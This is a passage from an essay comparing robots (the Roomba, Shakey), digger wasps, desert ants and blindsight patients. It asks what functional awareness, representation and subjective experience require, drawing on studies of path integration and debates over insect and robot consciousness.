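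Brooks says in *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?*, an essay he posted on his website decades later, that he is "pretty sure" no robot built so far has any subjective experience or sense of self. He prefers to discuss a robot's *Merkwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the part of the world that a creature can sense. Engineers can study this in a robot without settling whether it is conscious, because they know which sensors they installed and can trace where the signals go.

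Brooks's main example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, a company he co-founded. Early Roombas had no map. If a drive wheel failed, the robot kept running in a circle and gave no sign that anything was wrong. One sensor detected unusually dirty patches and another detected a full bin, but nothing in the robot connected filling the bin with having cleaned a lot. Later models could detect that a carpet tassel had caught in the brushes and run the brushes backwards to release it. They did not record where the tassel was to avoid it next time, which Brooks says even very simple animals would do.

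More recent Roombas use an upward-facing camera and a version of SLAM to build a map. Brooks says this is the closest a Roomba gets to remembering events, but he still sees no experience in it. A map is therefore not what he finds missing in the early models.

Brooks's reasons are mostly about research. Hardly anyone was trying to build a conscious robot, nobody had shown what one would be good for, and nobody knew how to build one, so he thinks robot consciousness won't happen by itself. I don't find this fully persuasive, because Brooks also thinks that consciousness emerges from the way an animal's body and nervous system are put together, and he had built a career on robots whose overall behaviour emerged from parts that did not contain it. Someone who accepts both ideas can't rule out an unintended experience just because nobody was aiming for one. Still, nothing about Genghis or the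 Roomba gives us reason to think they have experiences.

### The wasp and the cricket

Brooks calls the early Roombas insect-like because they did not notice when something went wrong. For decades the standard example of this failure in insects was the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to the entrance and leaves it there while she goes inside. Then she returns, pulls the cricket in and lays an egg, and the larva feeds on the cricket.

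In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches while the wasp was inside her burrow. She came out, found the cricket, and brought it back to the entrance. Then she went down alone again, as if she had not just done so. Fabre moved the cricket again, and she repeated the routine. He did this some forty times with one wasp before he gave up.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces how this observation became famous. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold it in a 1963 book about the brain, leaving out Fabre's name and comparing the wasp's behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. He thought sphexishness was the opposite of what people feel about their own consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used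 the story repeatedly over thirty years, partly to ask whether humans might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Many others repeated it as a fact about all *Sphex* wasps, and Keijzer lists a 2002 book by Brooks among the retellings.

Fabre's own account includes wasps that changed their behaviour, which the popular version leaves out. After the stubborn wasps, he tried another colony of the same species some distance away. There, a wasp took the cricket by its antennae after two or three trials and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same sooner or later. The next day, the wasps at a third site were stubborn again. Fabre treated the flexible wasps as exceptions, which suited his belief that instinct is fixed.

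Wooldridge probably had evidence against the simple story in front of him. One of the general references in his book is *The Science of Life*, published in 1931 by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. It tells Fabre's story and then, in the same paragraph, reports that the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham had got a different result. Later, the ethologist G. P. Baerends, then Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann, ran the test with wasps they had marked or otherwise followed individually. Keijzer collects their findings:

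| Study | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peckham and Peckham, around 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp, tested on several days, took the prey straight in after about four to seven repeats |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp took the prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all 15 times and 10 broke the routine |

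Brockmann's study is the most informative because it used many wasps and a fixed procedure. She put the prey in 15 places in random order, at distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm from the entrance and in four directions, and finally where the wasp had left it. Of the nine wasps missing from the table, five gave up searching for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. Of the 14 wasps she then retested, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it. So wasps of the same species behaved differently on the same test.

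None of these studies shows that a wasp would repeat the visit forever. Brockmann's test ended after 15 displacements with 12 wasps still repeating it, and Fabre lost patience with his wasp after about forty. Some of Baerends's wasps might also have seemed unable to break the routine if they had been tested only ten times.

### Reasons to repeat the visit

Going back into the burrow can make sense for a wasp. Some of Teschner's wasps went in head first, turned round inside and came out head first, ready to seize the caterpillar and drag it in backwards. The visit got them into position, and to skip it they had to learn to turn round at the entrance instead. Fabre did not record whether his wasps used the visit in this way. Brockmann thought repeated visits were almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck in the tunnel if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Parasites are also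 common around the nests, which might be another reason to check.

Prey also goes missing without human interference. Brockmann lists six natural ways this can happen, and Teschner saw caterpillars slide away from burrows on sandy slopes. One of his wasps, number 91, lost her caterpillar down a steep slope six times because she could not turn round quickly enough to grab it. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front end, dragged it above the hole, held it back with her legs while she turned, and then pulled it in.

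For the wasp, a missing cricket is only an unforeseen instance of a kind of problem her routine can handle. She searches, retrieves the cricket and starts again. An experimenter who moves the cricket after every visit creates something more like an unforeseen kind of problem. Nothing in nature is likely to move the cricket forty times in a row, and restarting the routine can't solve the problem.

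### What the loop leaves out

The persistent wasps were functionally aware of the cricket. To repeat the routine, a wasp had to detect that the cricket was no longer at the entrance, find it and bring it back. In Brockmann's tests the cricket's direction and distance changed from trial to trial, so no single fixed movement would have retrieved it every time. A wasp that retrieved it fifteen times showed each time that she could use information about her surroundings to guide her actions, which meets the definition of functional awareness.

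She did not use the fact that she had just inspected the burrow. This may be due to a gap in memory, or to a fixed link between putting down prey and going inside. Philosophers who cite the story often draw a further conclusion. Ruth Millikan says that the wasp seems not to understand the purpose of her own activity, and Peter Carruthers says that she seems to have no conception of its overall goal. They may be right, but an animal can know where a cricket is without understanding why it takes the cricket underground.

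Shakey would probably have failed the same test despite having a map. If an experimenter had kept putting BOX1 back in R2 after each push, PLANEX would have ordered the same push each time. A robot can therefore keep its model of a room accurate and still repeat a useless action, because its program doesn't count the attempts.

The wasps that broke the loop changed their routine after it had failed several times, which Shakey could not do. This is good evidence of flexibility but not necessarily of reasoning. Baerends explained the change by a hierarchy of internal states. While the state for drawing in a caterpillar is active, the wasp can switch among the few actions that belong to it, so skipping the nest visit might itself be one of her innate options. Neither the number of repeats nor the eventual change directly shows what the wasp understood.

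Keijzer suspects that the story has lasted partly because of how people recognise agents. In a 2003 study, Barrett and Johnson found that moving displays which usually look alive stop looking alive when viewers can start them at will. Fabre could start the wasp's routine at will, and Keijzer suggests, only as a hypothesis, that this makes her seem like a mechanism rather than an agent. If he is right, robots are even more prone to this effect, because their builders can trigger any reflex they like. Someone who makes Genghis walk by waving a hand in front of its sensors may feel sure that it has no awareness, but that feeling would come from being in control and would not be evidence about the robot.

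The wasps' other behaviour shows how much a single test can miss. *Ammophila adriaansei*, the species that repeated the visit up to twenty times for Baerends, looks after several nests at once and brings caterpillars to each over several days. Baerends and his future wife replaced some nests with plaster ones to change the number of caterpillars inside. When a wasp visited a nest without bringing prey, she adjusted how many caterpillars she brought to it afterwards, according to how far the larva had grown and how much food was left. One inspection affected how many she brought for the rest of that day and even into the next.

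## The desert ant and its running estimate of the way home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* keep a running estimate of the way back to their nest. A forager sets out alone, wanders over bare ground in North Africa until it finds food, and runs home in a straight line it may never have walked before. It can do this on salt pans with almost no landmarks, after trips of up to 1,200 m, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*.

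The ant falls somewhere between Genghis, which had no internal state about anything beyond the range of its sensors, and Shakey, which needed a list of statements about every room. The ant keeps track of one absent thing, its nest, and seems to do so without a map. Researchers disagree about whether the ant's estimate of the way home represents its position at all, and about whether the brain that maintains the estimate gives the ant experiences.

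### Adding up the steps

The ant navigates by path integration, which means it keeps a running estimate of its position by adding up each distance and direction it travels. It judges direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and distance mainly from the movements of its legs.

Each step of the outward trip can be drawn as an arrow with a length and a direction. If the steps are s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the arrow that leads home is

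home vector = −(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

Suppose an ant walks 30 m north from its nest and then 40 m east. Its home vector is then 30 m south and 40 m west, with a length of √(30² + 40²) = 50 m by Pythagoras' theorem. The ant runs 50 m roughly south-west instead of retracing the 70 m it has walked. However many turns it makes, it only has to remember two numbers, its distances north and east of the nest, because it can add each step to these totals and then forget the step.

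Real ants do not follow the formula exactly. Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, controlled the ants' outbound routes and compared their homeward directions with the correct ones. The ants made small, systematic errors, which suggests that they use a simpler calculation that approximates the true sum.

Other errors build up as the ant walks. Shakey had the same problem when it counted the steps of its motors, and dealt with it by photographing a doorjamb. An ant that reaches the end of its home vector without finding the nest searches in a widening spiral. Pfeffer, Wahl and Wolf (2020) compared this search in two species in *Accuracy and spread of nest search behaviour in the Saharan silver ant*. The search covers more ground after a longer foraging trip, which *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert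 ants* explains by the ant's falling confidence in its estimate. Shakey's model contained a separate number for the probable error. The ant may have something similar, but a fixed rule that widens the search after longer trips would produce the same behaviour.

### Ants that experimenters carried

Suppose somebody picks the ant up at the end of its outward trip and carries it 20 m east. The ant took no steps while it was carried, so its home vector is still 40 m west and 30 m south. It runs 50 m, arrives 20 m east of the nest, and searches there.

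Rüdiger Wehner, a zoologist at the University of Zürich, and his colleagues carried *Cataglyphis fortis* foragers from a feeder to a nearby spot. The ants ran the whole length of their home vectors, then searched around the place where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them. An Australian desert ant, *Melophorus bagoti*, runs only about half the distance before it starts to search, although it measures the full distance equally well. The home vector therefore does not fix what an ant will do, because different species use it differently.

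Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, used the same weakness to make ants run away from home. They had ants follow a familiar route with landmarks from the feeder to the nest twice in a row. If the feeder is 10 m north of the nest, the ant's home vector is zero after the first run south. When an experimenter carries the ant back to the feeder and it follows the landmarks south again, its running total puts it 10 m south of the nest, so its home vector points 10 m north. On unfamiliar ground, without landmarks to guide it, the ant runs north. An ant with a map showing the nest south of the feeder would presumably have gone south, as it had on every previous trip.

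Ants remember what their routes look like. *CATER*, which presents a system for tracking animals on video, reports an experiment in which ants ran home from a feeding site and were caught just before they entered the nest. By then their home vectors were close to zero and could not guide them. When released back at the feeding site, all 14 ants searched for a while and then retraced their earlier path, after only two visits to the site.

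These memories of views don't seem to form a map either. In another of Wehner's experiments, the experimenters moved ants that were on their way home to the path they normally took outwards. Although the ants had walked this path many times, they began to search as if the place were new to them, instead of heading for the nest or following the path backwards.

### Stilts and stumps

For a long time nobody knew how the ants measured distance. A heavy load doesn't affect their accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that they judge distance by the energy they spend. *Cataglyphis* ants also measure distance correctly in complete darkness, so they don't need to see how fast the scene moves past their eyes, which is how honeybees judge it. The remaining suggestion, from 1904, was that the ants add up their strides.

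Wehner tested this in 2006 with Matthias Wittlinger and Harald Wolf, two biologists at the University of Ulm. They trained ants to walk 10 m along a straight channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs short. Each ant then received a piece of food and ran home along a parallel channel that was much longer and had no nest in it. The researchers recorded where each ant stopped running straight and began to pace.

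They later put the ants back in the nest and tested them again when they next came to the feeder. This time the ants had walked out on their altered legs as well. Each group had 25 ants, and the figures below are the median distances at which the ants searched.

| Legs | Operation at the feeder | Operation before the trip out |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
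| Feet removed | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Cut halfway up the shin | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The right-hand column shows that ants with the same stilts or stumps found the correct distance when their legs were the same length on the way out and the way back. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the operation had injured or confused them.

The ants probably allow for their pace as well as the number of strides. A normal stride is 13.0 mm long, so the trip out takes about 770 strides. High-speed films of other ants gave average strides of 14.8 mm on stilts and 8.6 mm on the shorter stumps. If an ant took 770 strides home, it would stop after about 11.4 m on stilts and 6.6 m on stumps. The ants on stumps stopped close to the predicted distance, but those on stilts went almost 4 m farther than predicted. Wittlinger and his colleagues got a prediction of 14.25 m by assuming that ants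 on stilts would normally have walked much faster than these did under the weight of the glue and bristles. The following year they compared the strides of all the groups at a common stride rate, and the predictions again agreed with the distances.

*Cataglyphis* also measures distance by the movement of the scene past its eyes, according to *Two distance memories in desert ants*. Its stride-based measure is always active while it walks, but researchers can switch off the visual one by covering the lower part of the ant's eyes.

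### A pit across the route

A home vector gives a direction and a distance but contains nothing about obstacles. *Aversive view memories and risk perception in navigating ants* summarises experiments, published in 2020, in which Antoine Wystrach and colleagues put a pit across the path that desert ants took home. The ants fell in and landed among dry vegetation. They quickly learned to turn away from the views they had seen just before the fall, and after a few falls they took new routes around the pit.

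To learn this, the ants had to connect the fall with what they had seen a little earlier, because by the moment of the fall it was too late to turn. Their home vectors still pointed straight across the pit, but the memory of the earlier views now steered the ants to one side.

Such learning would have helped the robot that had no label for missing floor and drove into the hole. The ant may have no category for pits either, and it also falls in the first time. But it can associate a bad outcome with whatever it saw beforehand, so it doesn't need a category for each danger. A general rule like this can cover many dangers that neither a designer nor evolution has provided for individually, as long as the first encounter isn't fatal.

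Desert ants encounter some pits in nature, because antlions dig them to catch ants. In *Desert Ants Learn to Avoid Pitfall Traps While Foraging*, Bar, Marom and colleagues (2022) placed pits between a nest and food. At first the pits delayed the ants and lengthened their paths, but the ants fell in less often as they gained experience. When the researchers added or removed pits, the ants soon adjusted, but their paths were still longer than expected after the pits had gone. This looks a little like Shakey avoiding a box that somebody had taken away, though the effect in the ants was only partial.

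In a later study from the same laboratory, *Desert ants avoid ambush predator pits depending on position, visual landmarks*, Bar, Raveh-Pal and colleagues (2024) again found fewer falls over successive runs, but more cautiously suggested that the ants had either learned where the pits were or just become more careful. Extra care alone would not explain the detours in Wystrach's experiments, where the ants changed their route at a particular place.

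### Gallistel and Burge on the home vector

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel treats the home vector as a representation of the ant's position. In his account, a process in the brain represents something in the environment when the two have a matching structure and the animal uses the match to adapt its behaviour. The ant meets both conditions because its brain adds up its movements in the same way that they combine on the ground, and it uses the total to get home.

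The carried ant gives this view some support. It searches in the wrong place, acting exactly as it should if it were 20 m further west, and the easiest explanation is that its estimate is wrong by 20 m. An estimate that can be wrong has to be about something, in this case the ant's position relative to the nest.

The philosopher Tyler Burge accepts that the ant's state carries information about distance and direction and that the ant uses it, but he denies that this is enough for representation in the psychological sense. The ant's nervous system registers leg movements and light from the sky and performs a calculation on them. In his view, the ant can do all this without perceiving anything as being out in the world.

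For that, Burge requires perceptual constancy. The system must represent a thing, or its size, shape or position, as the same while the stimulation changes, and it must do so through a process that separates what belongs to the environment from what belongs to the stimulation. Averaging or filtering the input is not enough.

Seeing the size of a mug is a simple example. A mug 10 cm tall takes up an angle of about 5.7 degrees at a distance of 1 m, but only about 2.9 degrees at 2 m. A visual system that responded to the angle alone would treat it as two mugs of different sizes. For small angles measured in radians,

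size = distance × angle,

which gives 1 m × 0.1 = 10 cm in the first case and 2 m × 0.05 = 10 cm in the second. A visual system that takes account of distance in some such way can represent one constant size from two different images.

The home vector doesn't extract a constant nest from varying stimulation, because the nest doesn't stimulate the ant's senses at all while the ant is out foraging. The experiment with stilts is only weak evidence that the ant doesn't perceive the nest. The ant's estimate follows its strides even when they no longer match the distance it covers, but human vision also relies on something that is normally true. People who put on prism glasses reach to one side of a mug, and nobody concludes that they don't perceive the mug.

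Burge is right, then, that the ant does not perceive its nest by path integration. Whether it represents the nest depends on whether a state must come from perception to be about anything. Gallistel's account seems better here, because without it we can't easily describe the carried ant as mistaken. A person with closed eyes can also keep track of where the door is without perceiving it.

Ants may still perceive some of their surroundings. Burge credits some arthropods, including honeybees and jumping spiders, with visual perception. An ant could have perceptual constancy for a bush beside its route without having it for its nest.

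### A robot's odometer and its map

A robot that estimates its position by counting the turns of its wheels, a method engineers call dead reckoning, is like the ant. If someone fits wheels that are 10% larger without updating the program, the robot will record 10 m when it has driven 11 m. Its count can be accurate or inaccurate about its position, but it involves no stimulation from a chair or a door, so it fails Burge's test, as the home vector does.

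The map does better. In the example with the chair leg, the robot's corrected estimates put it at 0.98 m and the leg at 3.02 m, so the scanner should measure 2.04 m between them. If the robot drives on to 2.00 m, the measurement should fall to 1.02 m. The position of the leg is

position of leg = position of robot + measured distance,

which is 3.02 m both times. Like the visual system that combines an angle with a distance, the program combines a changing measurement with something else, the robot's own position, and gets a constant result. It therefore separates the change that comes from the robot's movement from the position of the leg, and Burge's criterion is largely about doing just that.

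There are two reasons to hesitate. First, the stored position stays the same even when the scanner is off, so some of the apparent constancy is only memory. A fair test has to use positions that the robot works out from new scans. Second, the constancy is unreliable, because the robot misjudges its own position when someone pushes a chair. But people make similar mistakes. A passenger in a stationary train can feel it start to move when the train alongside pulls out.

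So a mapping robot has at least a limited form of the constancy Burge looks for, though its dead reckoning lacks it. Even if that is enough for perception, it doesn't show that the robot has experiences, because Burge allows that perception can be unconscious.

### An argument that insects have experiences

Andrew Barron, a biologist, and Colin Klein, a philosopher, argue in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016) that the brain systems behind insect navigation support experience. When an animal moves, what it senses changes, so its brain has to work out which changes come from its own movement and which come from the world. Structures in the vertebrate midbrain help to do this by combining information about the surroundings, the body's needs and the body's movements. Barron and Klein argue that the resulting model, which presents the world from the animal's own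 position, is sufficient for subjective experience. Structures in the insect brain do a similar job, so on this view insects should have the capacity for experience too.

They use "experience" to mean very basic phenomenal consciousness, without any ability to reflect on it. Their main evidence about humans is that damage to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, often removes particular kinds of experience but leaves a person conscious, whereas damage to deeper structures can remove consciousness altogether. Insects have no cortex, so the claim about them is an argument by analogy from this human evidence.

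*Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016), by the same two authors, made the case at greater length and drew 19 commentaries in its first round. Several commentators thought the criterion was too easy to meet. Adamo (2016), in *Subjective experience in insects*, objected that some modern robots would have experiences under such a broad definition. She also pointed out that extra neurons are a proportionately greater burden for an insect than for a mammal, because the insect's brain is so small, and that natural selection might therefore not have favoured the neurons that experience requires.

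In *No proof for subjective experience in insects* (2016), Holk Cruse and Malte Schilling describe reaCog, a network that controls a six-legged walking robot. It chooses between actions, navigates and learns. It also contains a model of the robot's body, which it can use to plan ahead and invent new solutions. Cruse and Schilling say that reaCog should have subjective experience by Barron and Klein's standard. They find signs of access consciousness in it, but no grounds for inferring phenomenal consciousness, because nobody yet knows which processes produce it.

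Cruse and Schilling support this with an experiment on people. Participants learned to press a button when they saw a single square, but not when they saw two squares on either side of where it had been. The experimenters then showed the single square for about 30 milliseconds, followed by the two squares for longer. The participants pressed the button, yet they reported seeing only the two squares. Cruse and Schilling argue that if a stimulus can guide a person's action without the person experiencing it, then a similar function in an insect does not prove experience. This is a good objection to inferring experience from any single response. It is weaker against Barron and Klein, who say that a whole system of integration gives an animal the capacity for experience, but do not claim that the animal experiences everything that passes through the system.

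Cruse and Schilling also object that separate, fairly simple mechanisms can explain how ants and bees navigate, with no integrated model of space. An ant can have one memory for a vector and others for views, and no evidence shows that it can work out the spatial relation between arbitrary objects. The ants that failed to recognise their own outward path fit this description well. If Cruse and Schilling are right, the walking robot has an integrated model that the ant lacks.

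Key (2016) proposed the stricter condition that a brain capable of experience must contain networks that monitor and represent its sensory processing.

### The replies

Klein and Barron answered the commentators in *Insect consciousness* (2016). They thought Key's observing networks came close to putting a second brain inside the first. If he only meant that some networks summarise what others do and send signals back to them, they argued, insects already have those. They also replied that critics who saw experience as too advanced for an insect were assuming the answer, since Klein and Barron claim that experience is old and widespread.

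Klein and Barron did not rely on clever behaviour. In an earlier experiment, Barron and a colleague had given honeybees a visual choice, with a sweet reward for the right answer and bitter quinine for the wrong one. The bees did better overall when they could leave without choosing, especially on hard trials, as if they knew when they were unsure. But Klein and Barron point out that a bee might leave because neither choice attracts it more than the other. They conclude that behaviour alone will not settle the matter, and that researchers must also find out how the brain produces it.

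They were less clear about robots. In a separate letter, *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse* (2016), they said Adamo had misread them, because they do not simply define experience as integrated processing. They also insisted that any function they appeal to must be closely tied to problems animals faced in evolution, such as moving under their own control. That does not obviously exclude a mapping robot, which also moves under its own control and must separate its own movement from changes in the room.

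The chair robot's program already combines the robot's position with those of the landmarks. Klein and Barron also want the model to include information about the body's needs. An engineer could add the battery level and have the planner weigh going to the door against going to the charger. Described in general terms, the robot would then meet their 2016 criterion, unless it matters that its needs and its model did not evolve.

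### A criterion that depends on the method

Klein and Barron have since changed the theory in a way that deals with such robots directly. *Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron, 2025) begins with the problem of choosing what to do next. A foraging bee needs nectar and pollen, has limited energy and must avoid predators, and each choice affects its later options. Klein and Barron doubt that a brain can add all these considerations into one score, so they suggest that it gives each possible action several values at once.

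An ant carrying a crumb in the midday heat might rate running home high for both food and safety from the heat, and searching for a second crumb higher for food but very low for safety. To produce such ratings, its brain has to put what the ant senses, what its body needs and what it has learned into a common framework. Klein and Barron call the system that does this a phenomenal interface, and in insects they locate it in two connected regions. The central complex corrects for the insect's own movement and keeps track of its heading, even when the insect briefly loses sight of what it was steering by. The mushroom bodies store what things are worth to the insect, and hunger can change those values.

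This version relies less on maps. Klein and Barron say that the common framework need not be a simple map of the animal in the world, and that it represents the world only "from here", without any concept of a self. This weakens Cruse and Schilling's objection about navigation, since a home vector represents a place from here. Klein and Barron treat the insect's ability to hold a heading and store the vectors of its travels as an elementary form of spatial representation, which puts them nearer to Gallistel than to Burge. But the revised theory still requires an ant to bring its vector, its views and its needs together somewhere, so it also has a problem if separate mechanisms merely compete to control the ant's legs.

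Klein and Barron doubt that the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* qualifies. It does take its needs into account, since food attracts it less once it has eaten. But its different drives mostly work in parallel and inhibit one another, with no common framework.

They also think that room-cleaning robots are unlikely to qualify, even if it is true to say that such a robot moves, locates itself and maps its world. Their test is whether it solves these problems in the same way as an animal's interface does. They call the transformation that the interface performs π, and admit that nobody yet knows what it is. They don't restrict π to living things, and whether any artificial system performs it is an open question for research.

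This answers Adamo, but the new criterion is harder to apply. The 2016 criterion was clear enough to apply to a robot, and some robots seemed to meet it. The new one excludes the vacuum cleaner, but nobody can examine a robot's program for π until somebody specifies π. For now, the judgement that the robot lacks π rests on how different its program looks from an insect brain.

A machine that copied an insect's circuits would be harder to exclude on those grounds. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* describes recent simulations in which researchers connected models of fruit fly circuits to virtual bodies in virtual surroundings. The simulated flies walked, groomed themselves and looked for food. If the simulation reproduced the connections in enough detail, it might also perform π. Klein and Barron would then have to say whether performing π was sufficient or whether the flies also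 needed real bodies to keep alive.

Other researchers doubt that any such theory can yet settle whether insects have experiences. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, argues that there is no empirical method for establishing this, and that theories of consciousness disagree about whether consciousness needs particular biological structures. He grants that robots arguably have knowledge of their surroundings, so in his view experience can't consist in such knowledge. *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, a survey more sympathetic to the idea of insect minds, also accepts that no single line of evidence formally demonstrates that insects are conscious.

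## A blind patient who walked around obstacles

Two strokes left a patient known as TN blind, yet he walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything. Afterwards he said that he had seen nothing. His case is especially useful for testing whether steering around obstacles requires awareness of them, because a person, unlike an ant, can report what he experiences.

### TN in the corridor

TN had two strokes in 2003, 36 days apart. The first destroyed the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain, and the second destroyed it on the right. This area at the back of the brain, also called V1 or the striate cortex, is where the main pathway from the eyes reaches the cortex. Each side handles the opposite half of the visual field, so TN lost sight in both halves, though his eyes remained healthy.

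Several kinds of evidence pointed to TN being completely blind. In *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), the neuroscientist Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues report that brain imaging found no working visual cortex. Tests designed for him found no conscious vision, even of large targets. *Neural correlates of body and face perception*, a later study, describes him as living like a blind person, with a stick to find obstacles and someone to guide him.

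The researchers discovered his remaining ability by accident. *Blindsight colour perception opens up new questions about vision* (Young, 2025) says that somebody was guiding TN down a corridor when he moved, apparently to avoid a collision. The team then put boxes, chairs and other office equipment in a long corridor and asked him to walk down it without his cane. Scientific American's *Blindsight* says that he needed persuading. A teaching page from Hanover College adds that the researchers had told him the corridor was empty. Lawrence Weiskrantz, the psychologist who coined the word "blindsight", walked behind him.

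TN walked the corridor without touching anything. On the video he edges between a wastepaper basket and the wall, and goes around a camera tripod. De Gelder writes in Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind* that TN insisted afterwards he had just walked along the corridor. He was not aware of having seen anything or made any detours, and could not explain what he had done. Blind people can learn to get around by sound, but The Independent reports that the researchers took steps to exclude that explanation.

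### Helen

The idea for the test came from a rhesus monkey named Helen. Weiskrantz removed her primary visual cortex in the 1960s, and a year later she still seemed completely blind. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) recalls that, as Weiskrantz's student, he came to doubt that she was. The operation had left intact a second, older pathway from the eyes to the midbrain. Frogs see with the equivalent pathway, so he wondered why Helen could not.

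While Weiskrantz was away, Humphrey played with her and gave her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple in his hand. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. A stranger might have thought her sight was normal. But when something frightened her, she stumbled about as if in the dark, and Humphrey suspected she doubted that she could see.

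De Gelder's group later found evidence that people with blindsight use the same midbrain pathway, which includes the superior colliculus. They asked a patient with one blind side to press a button whenever a square appeared on his sighted side. He responded faster when a grey square appeared on his blind side at the same time, but not when a purple one did. The team had chosen a shade of purple that the superior colliculus cannot register. Scans showed that the superior colliculus responded most strongly to the grey square on the blind side.

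### From TN to a robot

TN's walk supports an argument about robots:

1. TN went around the tripod, so something in his brain registered where it was and changed his steps.
2. He had no visual awareness of the tripod.
3. A state can therefore register an obstacle and steer a body around it without visual awareness.
4. When a robot steers around a chair, this shows only that it has some such state, so its steering does not show that it is aware of the chair.

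The argument is mainly about phenomenal consciousness, in this case the experience of seeing a tripod. TN also seems to have lacked access consciousness of the tripod, since he could not say it was there or reason from its presence. He did have functional awareness of it, at least while he was getting past it. The argument therefore does not count against the claim that Shakey or a desert ant is functionally aware of its surroundings.

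The state that guided TN may also have been much simpler than a map. He could have reacted to each obstacle as it came into range, as Genghis did, and kept no record of it. Nothing in the published descriptions of the walk suggests that he could have turned round and pointed to the wastepaper basket. A robot that plans routes on a stored map does something TN's walk did not require, so someone might accept the argument about steering and still think that planning is evidence of awareness.

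In his 1995 paper separating access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, Ned Block pointed out that blindsight patients generally have to be prompted to guess what they are shown, and from a short list of options. A thirsty patient does not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of the visual field. Some philosophers concluded that experience must be what enables people to act on what they see. Block replied that these patients lack access as well as experience, so the missing access might explain why they don't reach.

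To separate access to information from experience, Block described a "super-blindsighter", who has learned to prompt himself to guess what is on his blind side. The knowledge that a glass is there simply comes to him, the way some people just know what time it is. He can mention the glass, plan around it and drink from it, but he says he has no experience of seeing it. Block did not claim that anyone like this existed. If such a person is possible, giving a robot's reasoning and speech programs access to its map would make the robot more like the super-blindsighter than like TN, but would still leave open whether it has any experience.

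The philosopher David Armstrong gave the more ordinary example of a long-distance driver who "comes to" and realises that he has been driving for miles without being aware of it. He must have registered the bends and the other cars, or he would have crashed. This is weaker evidence than TN's walk because the driver can see. He may have experienced every bend and forgotten it, or been thinking about something else and never noticed that he was seeing the road. Armstrong thought that the driver perceived the road and lacked only awareness of his own mental states.

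### Caution as an explanation

The second step of the argument relies on what patients say. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2020), the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight patients do have visual experiences, but ones so faint and so unlike ordinary sight that they are unwilling to call them seeing. He bases this on signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can detect something from how willing they are to say they detected it.

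Suppose a patient's visual system produces a number on every trial. The number averages 0 when the screen is blank and 2 when it shows a faint line, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′, so here d′ = 2. When the experimenter asks whether there was a line, the patient says yes only if the number is above some criterion. A very cautious patient who set his criterion at 4 would say yes on only about 2% of the trials that had a line.

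Now suppose the experimenter shows the line in one of two time intervals and makes the patient choose between them. He can pick whichever interval produced the larger number, so his caution no longer matters. The probability that he is right is

Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 92%,

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The same signal produces 2% in one test and 92% in the other. An experimenter who assumed that "no" meant "no experience" would report a spectacular case of unconscious vision.

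Other findings also suggest that the question patients are asked matters. In Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues' *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), a patient called GR showed the usual signs of blindsight in two experiments, but a third suggested that GR had severely degraded conscious vision. *The nature of blindsight*, a review, notes that some patients do better when asked to report being "aware" of a signal than "seeing" it.

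It is less clear that Phillips's explanation covers TN's walk. He limits his argument to deliberate judgements, such as saying whether a line is horizontal, and sets aside the automatic control of movement. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), he argues that researchers should assume perception is conscious until shown otherwise. TN's remarks after the walk would not be enough to show that his perception was unconscious. TN was answering a general question about a walk he had already finished. He also failed to notice his own sidesteps, which he could presumably have felt in his legs, so his account may have left out experiences as well as movements.

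### Michel and Lau's reply

Matthias Michel, a philosopher, and Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist, answered Phillips in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021). Their best evidence comes from GY, who lost nearly all of his left visual cortex after a road accident at age eight and is blind on his right side. Persaud and colleagues showed him weaker stimuli on his good side so that he could tell stimuli apart equally well on both sides. He still reported awareness in 43% of trials on his good side and only 3% on his blind side.

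GY was as willing to bet money on his answers on his blind side as on his sighted side, so he doesn't seem to have been generally more cautious about the blind side. But his high bets matched correct answers less closely there. He knew he was doing well overall but couldn't tell whether he had got a particular trial right.

Phillips can reply that GY used a separate criterion for each side, because whatever he experienced on the blind side did not seem visual to him. Michel and Lau find this contrived. People with normal sight are not good at using different criteria for different places. And when experimenters altered the contrast or speed of a stimulus within GY's blind side, his reports changed without a matching change in his performance.

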